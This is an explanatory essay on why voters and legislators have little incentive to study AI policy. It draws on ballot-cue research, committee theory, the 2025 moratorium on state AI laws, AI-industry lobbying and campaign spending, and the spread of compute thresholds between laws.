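An adviser could test whether a group's ignorance of an AI bill is mostly rational or mostly inadvertent. The adviser would send a third of the members a link to a short explanation of the bill. Another third would get the same link with one surprising fact, such as that the company sets its own danger thresholds. The last third would get the link and be told that they are among twelve people whose advice will go to a legislator. If the surprising fact gets many more people to read the explanation, much of the ignorance was inadvertent. If only the last group reads it, the ignorance was mostly rational.

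### Voting well without studying

The main defence of uninformed voters is that they don't need to study an issue, because they can follow a cue from someone who already has. The best-known evidence for this comes from car insurance.

In 1988 Californians voted on five competing ballot measures on insurance, and neither party had lined up behind any of them. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters for *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) and found that badly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position on a measure voted much as well-informed voters did.

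The political science blogger jbroad re-analysed Lupia's data in 2019 and found that the size of the effect depends on how one scores knowledge. Lupia had asked which measures would bring in each of four policies, and gave points for correctly leaving a measure unmarked. Someone who left the whole page blank could score 13 out of 20 and count as well informed, while someone who ticked "don't know" got nothing. Random guessing would have put almost half of people in the well-informed group. jbroad rescored the answers by adding a point for each correct choice and subtracting one for each wrong choice.

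The table shows how far badly informed voters were, in percentage points, from voters who knew both the facts and the industry's position.

| Measure | Knew the cue, Lupia's scoring | Didn't know it, Lupia's scoring | Knew the cue, rescored | Didn't know it, rescored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prop 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Prop 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Prop 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
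| Prop 104 | 0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Prop 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The original result was overstated, but the cue still closes most of the gap on every measure. Under either scoring, people who knew the cue but few facts voted more like the best-informed group than people who knew the facts but not the cue did. This doesn't prove that the cue caused the votes, because people who notice where an industry stands may differ in other ways.

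Over $81 million went into the five campaigns, more than three-quarters of it on the insurers' side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*. All three measures that the insurers sponsored still lost. Proposition 103 passed with the backing of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, although consumer activists had spent only about $2 million. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, 70% of voters viewed Nader favourably, including 60% of Republicans. Voters already knew both sides, so they could vote with Nader and against the insurers.

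Later studies were less encouraging. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins questioned 1,002 San Diego voters leaving the polls in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. They asked voters whether they favoured much more renewable power even at higher prices, and how they had voted. They found that 26% had voted against their own stated preference. Voters who knew the facts, or knew that the utilities opposed the measure, were no less likely to do so. Most of the mismatches were "no" votes from people who favoured renewable power, which suggests that confused voters reject complicated measures to be safe. These voters may also have thought this measure a bad way to get renewable power. Voters could likewise reject an AI measure even if most of them agreed with its aim.

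Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, ran 15 tests of endorsements on three ballot measures in North Carolina and California. The endorsement made a significant difference in only seven, though the effect on votes was often large in those seven.

Lupia had never claimed that cues always work. He and Mathew McCubbins modeled when a listener will believe a speaker who says that an option is better or worse than the alternative, but who may be lying. In the model, set out in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), the listener must think it more likely than not that she and the speaker want the same outcome, and must think there is some chance that the speaker knows something she doesn't. If she doubts the speaker's motives, a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will check the statement, or a visible sacrifice that the speaker makes in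 order to speak can make up for it.

A telephone survey of 1,464 people also tested the idea. Some heard that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending more on prisons. The host's influence depended on whether respondents thought he knew about the subject and usually agreed with them. His ideology had no separate effect once these perceptions were taken into account.

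The model requires only that the listener *perceives* shared interests, and she can be wrong. In 1988 the insurers channelled money through groups that looked like consumer organisations. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, showed that without enough credible cues, rational voters can choose the option that leads to the result they like least, which well-funded interests can exploit.

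### Whom to follow on AI

Most people rely on party labels in a presidential election, but these are a poor guide to frontier AI. Governor Newsom and Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047, a fellow Democrat's bill that Elon Musk supported. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, so a candidate's party is little help in predicting whether they would support a given bill.

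Voters could vote against whatever AI companies want, as Californians did with insurers. People distrust the companies enough to do this. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 21% chose the companies. But the companies are more divided than the insurers were, and a company may support a rule because it is sensible or because it would hurt smaller rivals. Its support is most informative when the rule would clearly cost it money, which is the visible cost in Lupia and McCubbins's model.

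Independent experts came first in the same question, but even with three choices each, only 48% of respondents picked them. A third chose a new federal agency, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The label "independent experts" also doesn't specify which experts, and experts disagree. Voters who wanted to follow Nader in 1988 knew his name and roughly what he stood for. Probably no AI researcher comes close to being known and liked by 60% of Republicans.

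Organisations that voters already know, such as a union, a church, a doctors' association or a consumer group, may do better. They meet the first condition, shared interests, because members have seen them act on other issues for years, but they usually fall short on the second because they know little about AI. An adviser who wants sound cues to reach voters could therefore brief a few such groups, so that their members need not each study the subject. Ten hours of reading achieves more when a group uses it to give a million members good advice than when one member does it alone.

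Lupia also advises showing people who is paying. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, written around the time of California's recall election, Lupia wrote that voters choose more like informed citizens when they can easily follow the money, and that they need competing endorsers to compare. For an AI bill, this could be a single page listing who supports it, who opposes it, what each side would gain or lose, and who funds the groups with unfamiliar names. A voter can read that in two minutes, and it will stay current much longer than an explanation of the technology.

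## Why a legislator gains little by studying AI policy

A legislator's vote is far more likely to decide the outcome than a voter's. If the other 434 members of the US House of Representatives each tossed a coin, they would split evenly about 4% of the time, leaving the last member to decide. On a committee of 25, this would happen 16% of the time. The real chance is usually much lower because parties mostly vote together, but even if it were a hundredth as high in the House, it would be 1 in 2,600, compared with 1 in 60 million for the average voter in a presidential election.

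Under the same assumptions as for the voter, including that the better policy is worth $1,000 to each American, a legislator's ten hours of study are worth nearly $13 million to the country. Her own share is about four cents, and her salary is the same whether she studies or not. So whether she studies AI depends on how much time she has and what else she gains from it.

### How much time there is

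At two minutes a page, a 1,000-page bill takes 33 hours to read, not counting time to look up the older laws it amends. Members of Congress sometimes get less than a day. In *Information Control*, the political scientist Curry (2011) gives the example of the 2009 economic stimulus. Negotiators filed the final text, 1,100 pages and 175,000 words, at about 10:30 one night. The House began debating it 13 hours later and passed it that afternoon. Curry calculated that reading it would have taken about 14.5 hours at 200 words a minute, and 21 hours at the slowest speed he cites for real understanding.

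In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft federal framework for frontier models. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts it at nearly 270 pages, which would take about nine hours to read. A member could find nine hours for one bill, but there are also bills on every other subject to read.

State legislators face more AI bills, often with less time. Transformer, a news site about AI, counted 1,346 in 48 states by mid-2026, or about 28 a state. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted more than 1,500 in 45 states, or about 33 a state. Transformer's number of states looks slightly high, since Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) lists only 46 legislatures meeting that year, but the average hardly changes. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence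 (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 such bills nationwide in 2023.

A legislator who spent two hours on each of 28 AI bills, enough to read it and hear an argument from each side, would need 56 hours. Wyoming's constitution allows its legislature 20 legislative days in even-numbered years, according to Squire (2017). At ten hours a day, those 56 hours would be more than a quarter of the session, leaving the rest for schools, roads and the budget.

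That overstates the burden somewhat, because a small state probably gets fewer bills than average and most bills die before a vote. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, fewer than four a state. A legislator could study four bills in a day. But if she waits until they reach the floor, the sponsors and the committee have usually settled most of the text.

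Legislators are also busy the rest of the year. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL 2024) cites a survey in which members of the most professional legislatures said the job takes 84% of full-time hours, and members of the least professional said 57%. Those figures include campaigning and helping constituents, and many part-time legislators have another job.

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reviews studies in which legislators had far too much information and were unsure which of it to trust.

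### Visible positions pay better than knowledge

Voters can see that a legislator has sponsored a bill or given a speech, but few can tell whether she understood it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" with no other instructions. Such a boss has good reason to put out a bill but little reason to learn how it would work.

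Legislators seldom suffer for voting on measures they haven't read. Zelizer describes how Tom Moore, a Texas state representative, introduced a resolution in 1971 praising Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for "unconventional techniques involving population control". The Texas house passed it unanimously, and Moore, who had meant it as a prank on his colleagues, then withdrew it.

Members complain about having no time to read serious bills, but this rarely changes their votes, and they seem to complain mainly about bills they oppose. In 2017 Senator Jon Tester protested that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. Republicans had made much the same complaint about the Affordable Care Act, which Tester supported, and two of those Republicans later voted for the tax bill.

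Committee posts may reward loyalty more than knowledge. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) describes a leading theory in which party leaders use committee seats to reward members who follow the party line. If that theory is right, a member who masters AI and then breaks with her party on an AI bill damages her career. Fundraising also takes time, and Curry lists it with meetings, hearings and votes as commitments that overlap in a member's schedule. Donors, like voters, can see how a member voted much more easily than how well she understood the bill.

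Expertise is a public good within a legislature, as informed voting is in Downs's account. If one member learns to tell a sound evaluation of an AI model from a poor one, the chamber can pass better laws, and colleagues who learned nothing benefit as much as she does, though she did all the work. Zelizer, summarizing the theorists, adds that she has no credible way to share what she knows, because her colleagues can't easily tell her expertise from her politics.

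A legislator also takes her expertise with her when she leaves office. California allows a legislator 12 years in total, so a member who studies AI in her tenth year can use the knowledge in office for only two more. Powell lists term limits, low pay and short sessions as ways states try to keep their legislatures part-time, and all three reduce what a member gains from studying AI. Turnover can also help, since a newcomer may have worked with current AI models that a veteran hasn't used.

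What expertise can bring a legislator is influence over her colleagues, and the chamber's rules affect how much.

### Why a chamber gives specialists special powers

The US House often votes on bills under a closed rule, which bars amendments, so members can only accept the committee's version or keep the existing law. A majority has to agree to the rule, which is odd because it limits the majority's own choices. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) argues that the majority accepts this limit to make committees willing to learn about policy. Political scientists call this the informational theory of committees.

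Their model is easier to follow with an example. Imagine a rule on frontier AI whose right level of strictness depends on how dangerous the models are. Strictness runs from 0 to 1, and the facts could make any point on that scale the right one. The chamber wants the strictness that fits the facts. The committee wants 0.1 more than that, perhaps because people who worry about AI asked to join it. They then act in this order:

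1. The chamber chooses an open rule, which allows any amendment, or a closed rule.
2. The committee decides whether to do the work of finding out the facts. The chamber can see whether it did the work but not what it found.
3. The committee proposes a bill.
4. The chamber infers what it can from the proposal and votes.

If nobody learns anything, the chamber's best guess is 0.5. Gilligan and Krehbiel measure the chamber's loss as the squared distance between the outcome it wanted and the outcome it got. With a guess of 0.5, that loss averages 0.083.

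Under an open rule, an informed committee can't credibly report exactly what it found. If the chamber took its proposals at face value, a committee with a bias of 0.1 toward strict rules would ask for 0.7 whenever the right answer was 0.6. The chamber expects this and marks the number down, so the committee would have to exaggerate more, and exact numbers stop meaning anything. The chamber can then work out only whether the right answer is above or below 0.3. It learns much more from a proposal for a mild rule than from one for a strict rule, because a committee that leans strict wouldn't propose a mild rule without good reason.

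A committee that studies an issue does all the work but gets only part of the benefit, so it often doesn't study the issue even when the total benefit would justify the work.

A closed rule, which bars the chamber from amending the committee's bill, gives the committee more reason to learn the facts. Suppose the existing law is at 0.5. When the right answer is far from 0.5, the chamber prefers a bill that is 0.1 too strict over the existing law, so the committee gets exactly what it wants. The chamber gets a law that is a little too strict but reflects the facts.

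The table applies Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas to this example and to a committee with twice the bias. The last two rows give the highest cost the committee would accept to learn the facts, measured on the same scale as the losses.

| | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamber's loss if nobody learns | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Chamber's loss with an informed committee, open rule | 0.031 | 0.061 |
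| Chamber's loss with an informed committee, closed rule | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Most the committee would pay to learn, open rule | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Most the committee would pay to learn, closed rule | 0.088 | 0.081 |

With the smaller bias, the closed rule halves the chamber's loss and makes the committee willing to put about two-thirds more effort into learning. With the larger bias, the committee would still study the issue under a closed rule, but the chamber would gain almost nothing because the committee would use its power to get the policy it prefers. Under an open rule, the chamber learns nothing from the committee's proposals once the bias reaches 0.25, and the committee has no reason to study the issue.

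Krehbiel developed the theory in a 1991 book. In Curry's summary, a majority can safely hand power to specialists because it approves committee members, elects the chamber's leaders and votes on every bill.

Battaglini and colleagues tested a later version of the model in a laboratory, with two informed committee members who were biased in opposite directions. As the theory predicts, the members improved the legislature's decisions, but were less useful when their biases were larger. But the closed rule, proposed as a remedy for bias, did not produce better-informed decisions, and the legislature did better under the open rule.

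Adding a second expert didn't help either. Players who received conflicting recommendations tended to "freeze" and ignore both. Legislators may well do the same when a safety researcher and a company scientist contradict each other about AI.

Evidence from Congress supports the theory somewhat better. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) used House votes to estimate members' biases and found that bills from more biased sponsors were less likely to get a closed rule. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who changed committees. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he found that when a member joined a new committee mid-term, her usual allies began voting with her more often on that committee's issues.

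According to an article published by LSE (2017), putting members on committees they hadn't asked for can also limit the bias that comes from letting enthusiasts choose their committees, while keeping the benefits of specialisation.

### Leaders who keep information scarce

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the majority sets the rules so that it will learn more. Curry's 2015 book *Legislating in the Dark* describes a House in which party leaders and committee chairs gain from other members' ignorance. Ordinary members have smaller staffs and depend on leaders and chairs to find out what a bill contains. Leaders and chairs can hold back the text, call a vote at short notice or put many subjects into one huge bill. In 2025 a group of Republican senators tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget package.

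Leaders restrict information because the more people study a bill, the more likely someone is to find a reason to object to it. In his earlier study, Curry interviewed 30 members and staff and analysed more than 270 important bills from 2001 to 2008. Leaders restricted information most on their own priorities and on bills likely to attract outside interest groups. They restricted it less when the public was paying attention. Curry found many of his interviewees through other interviewees, so they may not be typical, but the data on bills don't have that weakness.

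John Boehner's career shows that both parties do this. As Republican minority leader in 2009, he attacked the stimulus bill because "not one member has read this". By October 2015 he was Speaker, and conservative Republicans revolted because, they said, he had cut them out of the legislative process. One of them, Justin Amash, complained to reporters of a "top-down system", according to Washington Monthly (2016).

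Curry's account weakens Krehbiel's assurance that members can keep specialists and leaders in check. Members can vote down a bill they distrust, but first they have to find out what is wrong with it, which takes time they don't have. Getting the text earlier would help only a little. The Scholars Strategy Network's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need* points out that most ordinary members lack the knowledge to see what a bill would do even when they have read it.

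Curry's later article, *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* (2018), drew on staff interviews and every House floor amendment from 2005 to 2008. It found that committees could still use their expertise to influence colleagues and shape laws. Although leaders can control when members see a bill, they have less control over whom members believe about it.

A ban on amendments to an AI bill looks like the bargain in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model if members had the text for weeks before the vote and a clear report of what the committee had learned. If they had the text for only one night, Curry's account fits better.

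### Congress's AI specialists

Few members could write a frontier AI bill themselves. Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and ran a video-game company. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a degree in computer science. Don Beyer of Virginia has studied machine learning. Even a dozen members with such backgrounds would be under 3% of the House.

Under the informational theory, a dozen specialists could be enough if the other members had reason to believe them. Colleagues learn most from a specialist who proposes something against his known leanings, such as a strict rule from a member who usually wants light regulation. They should also learn more from a proposal that specialists with different leanings make together. Obernolte wrote the Great American AI Act with Trahan, a Democrat, and members of both parties have more reason to trust it than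 a bill from either of them alone.

The committee system helps these specialists less than the theory predicts. In the model, a committee learns about a subject because it will shape the law. But a bill on frontier AI can involve several House committees at once: Energy and Commerce for business regulation, Science for technical standards, Judiciary for lawsuits and Foreign Affairs for chip exports. A committee that controls only one part of the bill has much less reason to understand the rest, and members who want one trusted source may find four committees instead.

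AI committees also have to get many of their facts from the companies they would regulate. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* models a committee that must learn from a lobbyist with his own interests, and finds that the chamber can sometimes do best by appointing a biased committee. Congress therefore shouldn't assume that the most neutral members will learn the most from an AI company, though the model doesn't show which way a committee on AI should lean.

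### What changed when AI became a campaign issue

Navigator's polls showed that AI became much more salient in 2026, which raised the reward for having a position on it. Hammond told Transformer that congressional offices have to deal with AI now that it is "in their face."

The states passed laws mostly on the parts of AI that voters meet in daily life. By July they had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner, and 28 on data centres, many meant to give states more control over how the centres are built and run. Brennen found that only Illinois was about to join California and New York in having a frontier AI law.

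Legislators had a legal reason as well as an electoral one to choose child safety and data centre infrastructure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, but the order named both subjects among the areas that the federal government should leave to the states.

The campaign seems to have encouraged members of Congress to talk about AI more than legislate on it. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs. Campaigning leaves members less time to legislate, and a speech about AI takes less time to prepare than a law.

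Public attention could still make study more worthwhile. Curry found that leaders restrict information less on bills the public is watching, so members may get more time to read a prominent AI bill. A mistake in such a bill is also more likely to appear in an opponent's advertisement. But both effects apply mainly to the parts of a bill that voters follow, and few will follow a clause on how a company sets its danger thresholds.

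### Britain, where the ministry holds the expertise

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that in a parliamentary system, civil servants in the ministries do much of the work that Congress expects its members and their staff to do. In Britain, government departments prepare most of the bills that become law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and can pay above normal civil service limits to attract experts.

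This partly solves the problem of turnover, because officials stay when members of parliament lose their seats. It also lets ministers get advice from people who have tested the models, which few members of Congress can do without going outside Congress.

An ordinary British MP has even less reason to study AI than an American legislator. A government with a solid majority can usually pass its bills whatever one MP thinks, and the government, rather than a committee of MPs, controls the drafting. MPs judge those bills partly on information from the government itself, much as members of the US House depend on their leaders for information. Expertise in a ministry doesn't guarantee legislation either, since Britain has one of the strongest government teams for testing frontier AI but has not passed a frontier AI law.

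## How ignorance shapes AI laws

Ignorance has shaped a law if legislators with the same values would have voted differently had they known more. Nobody can test this directly, but signs of it include legislators changing sides after learning what a bill contains, copying numbers without the reasons behind them, and passing laws in response to headlines. All three have happened in AI policy. Some cases weakened the rules, some could make them too strict, and some drew attention away from larger risks.

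### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 US House Republicans put most of President Trump's domestic programme into one budget bill of more than 1,000 pages, the One Big Beautiful Bill. A section of about 450 words on pages 278 and 279 barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to buy, install or run (Tuquero 2025, PolitiFact). If the section had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which it passed four months later.

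The House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote on X that she had not known about the section and would have voted no if she had. The Washington Examiner (2025) collected critical replies from Democrats, including Ted Lieu's "PRO TIP" that it helps to read things before voting on them. On 5 June Greene chaired a House hearing on AI and said she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

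The margin was one vote, so Greene's vote was pivotal, which rarely happens to a House member. Reading the section would have taken her about two minutes. The committee that wrote it had published it more than a week before the vote, and by 16 May state attorneys general and securities regulators had publicly objected to it. But Greene had no particular reason to turn to page 278, because she was taking her cue from her party's leaders, who she assumed wanted what she wanted. They did on taxes and the border but not on states' rights, and she learned of that difference only after the vote.

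The bill might have passed even if Greene had read it. She also disliked its cost and voted for it anyway, and leaders who needed one more vote might have found it elsewhere. Still, few politicians volunteer that they haven't read a bill, and she wasn't the only one. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, told a town hall that another provision, which would have made it easier for the government to defy court orders, was "unknown to me" when he voted (The Daily Beast, *Town Hall Erupts at GOP Rep’s Confession About Trump’s ‘Beautiful’ Bill*). Deadline Detroit reported that 21 members of Congress had warned Speaker Mike Johnson about that provision in a letter dated two days before the vote.

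Some members who had read the AI section seem to have misread it. At Greene's hearing, Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, defended it as a request that states pause enforcement, but the House text made the pause mandatory.

The section changed several times in the Senate. Budget bills that pass by simple majority may not contain matters unrelated to the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants, which states would lose if they kept regulating AI. By late June, according to The Markup, senators had cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican opponent, agreed to a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to strike the whole section, and on 1 July the Senate did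 so by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to Inside Privacy.

Senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest. Tech Policy Press noted that Cruz urged the chamber to drop the section after his deal collapsed. Some Republican objectors had also known about the section for weeks. They thought their states had good AI laws or feared for their broadband grants, according to Axios (2025).

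People outside Congress did most of the reading. More than party or interest group lines were crossed in the opposition, as 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against the ban, and the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. The state legislators had a strong reason to study the two pages, which would have cancelled their own work. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight, a term Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz coined in 1984. Legislators wait for the people affected to complain instead of looking for problems themselves. It worked here because 40 days passed between the House vote and the final text, and the bill still had to go through the Senate. There is no such check on a clause added on the last night, or on one that harms people who don't know they are affected.

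When legislators pass a clause they haven't read, whoever wrote it gets what they wanted. In 2025 that was less regulation, but a badly drafted strict rule could pass in the same way.

### Preemption since the vote

Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, kept trying after July 2025. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans circulated new language that November. The next month, Trump signed an executive order that assigned a special task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal rules.

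Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state law alone. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

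Congress's leading bill grew out of a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June that proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan published a summary that calls instead for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take over the House in January, so floor preemption has a better chance than it did before.

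Well-informed people still disagree about preemption. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a debate in Washington on 1 December between Butler, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association. Schruers wanted one national standard, and pointed to state laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the data they may use to do it. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and child safety to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government, and he objected to even a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

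Members could easily repeat Greene's mistake on this bill, because a "national standard" can be either a floor or a ceiling for state laws, and one sentence may determine which. A member should ask which one the bill sets, whether "new" obligations include state laws already in force, and who decides whether a state law is more protective.

### Lobbyists and the information subsidy

Members who don't have time to read bills still need amendments, questions for hearings and answers for reporters, and lobbyists will supply all of these for free. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists give their allies the policy research, political intelligence and labour that those allies lack, known as the information subsidy. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which doesn't fit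 well with earlier theories that lobbyists buy votes or change minds.

Suppose a legislator's office has 40 staff hours a week and prefers to spend 10 on AI and 30 on housing. A lobbyist for an AI company who likes the legislator's views offers 20 hours of free research and drafting on AI. With 60 hours in total, the office would prefer to keep the same proportions and spend 15 on AI and 45 on housing, but the lobbyist's hours can't be used for housing. The office therefore spends all 40 of its own hours on housing and leaves AI to the lobbyist. Without anyone changing their mind or taking a bribe, work on AI has doubled from 10 hours to 20, and the lobbyist does all of it.

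A legislative office that distrusted a company would turn down its offer of free help, since staff would have to check every line. So this help mostly changes how hard legislators work on an issue and whose facts they use, and has less effect on which side they take. It pushes the law towards the interests of groups that can afford to provide the staff time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, or $14,000 for each member of Congress. That was 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold,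 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

These totals cover all of their lobbying, including on antitrust, data centres and children's use of social media, so the companies spend less than this on frontier AI rules. The number of lobbyists is perhaps more informative. Moran (2026) says in an opinion piece, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 350 in total.

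Safety advocates also subsidize legislators' work. In California, outside groups formally sponsor bills and often help write them, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was a sponsor of SB 1047. Legislators who voted for that bill relied on outsiders' work just as much as those who took the companies' advice to oppose it.

### Campaign money

Campaign spending is much larger than lobbying and informs people much less. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't have to name their donors.

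AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent the most. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

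Over a quarter of that was spent on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost.

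AI money pays for much of the argument on both sides, so a voter who wants an adviser with no stake in the answer has few choices. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but in the Bores race the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side.

### Two laws on derivatives

The same thing happened earlier in finance. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most privately traded derivatives from federal regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The act was part of an enormous spending bill, and its final text appeared one day before it passed.

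By mid-2008 the face value of such contracts worldwide had grown about sevenfold, to over $670 trillion. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay out, and government support for the company eventually reached $182 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report called the 2000 law a "key turning point" on the way to the crisis, though the commission's Republican members dissented.

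Hurried reading explains less of this case than the dates suggest, although it resembles the moratorium and ended worse. The House had passed an earlier version on its own that October by 377 votes to 4. In 1999 the Treasury secretary, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the heads of the two market regulators had recommended the exemption. Members followed bad advice from the best-qualified people they could find. One senior official, Brooksley Born, had seen the problem. She ran one of those regulators until 1999, and when she proposed in 1998 to look into regulating these contracts, Congress barred her agency from acting for about six months. A member who had studied derivatives for a week would have found that Greenspan and Born disagreed, and would probably have sided with Greenspan.

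The second case is closer to an information subsidy. After the crisis, Congress required banks to move some derivatives trading out of the units that hold insured deposits. In May 2013, The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to undo most of that rule, and that two key paragraphs matched the bank's draft almost word for word. The House passed the bill in October by 292 to 122. The Senate didn't take it up, but a version became law in December 2014, again inside a year-end spending bill.

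Some supporters understood what they were supporting. Jim Himes, a Democratic cosponsor, had worked at Goldman Sachs. The rule also had respectable critics, including Sheila Bair, who had run the agency that insures deposits. But most of the 292 were not former bankers, and few of them could have told a sensible correction from a favour to Citigroup. It would have helped them to know who wrote the draft, but they had to learn that from a newspaper. A legislator who knows nothing about AI can still ask who wrote the first draft of an AI bill and what they left out.

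### How one number spread

Legislators who lack time to work out a definition borrow one, and the compute threshold is the clearest example in AI law.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Further condition | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | None | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
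| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Biden's officials set the threshold at 10^26 operations, somewhat above the largest models of 2023, so that the order would apply to the next generation. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that point. The threshold remained in use after the order was revoked, and New York adopted it too. New York's legislature first passed a bill covering developers that had spent over $100 million on computation, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul accepted adopted California's revenue threshold and much of its wording.

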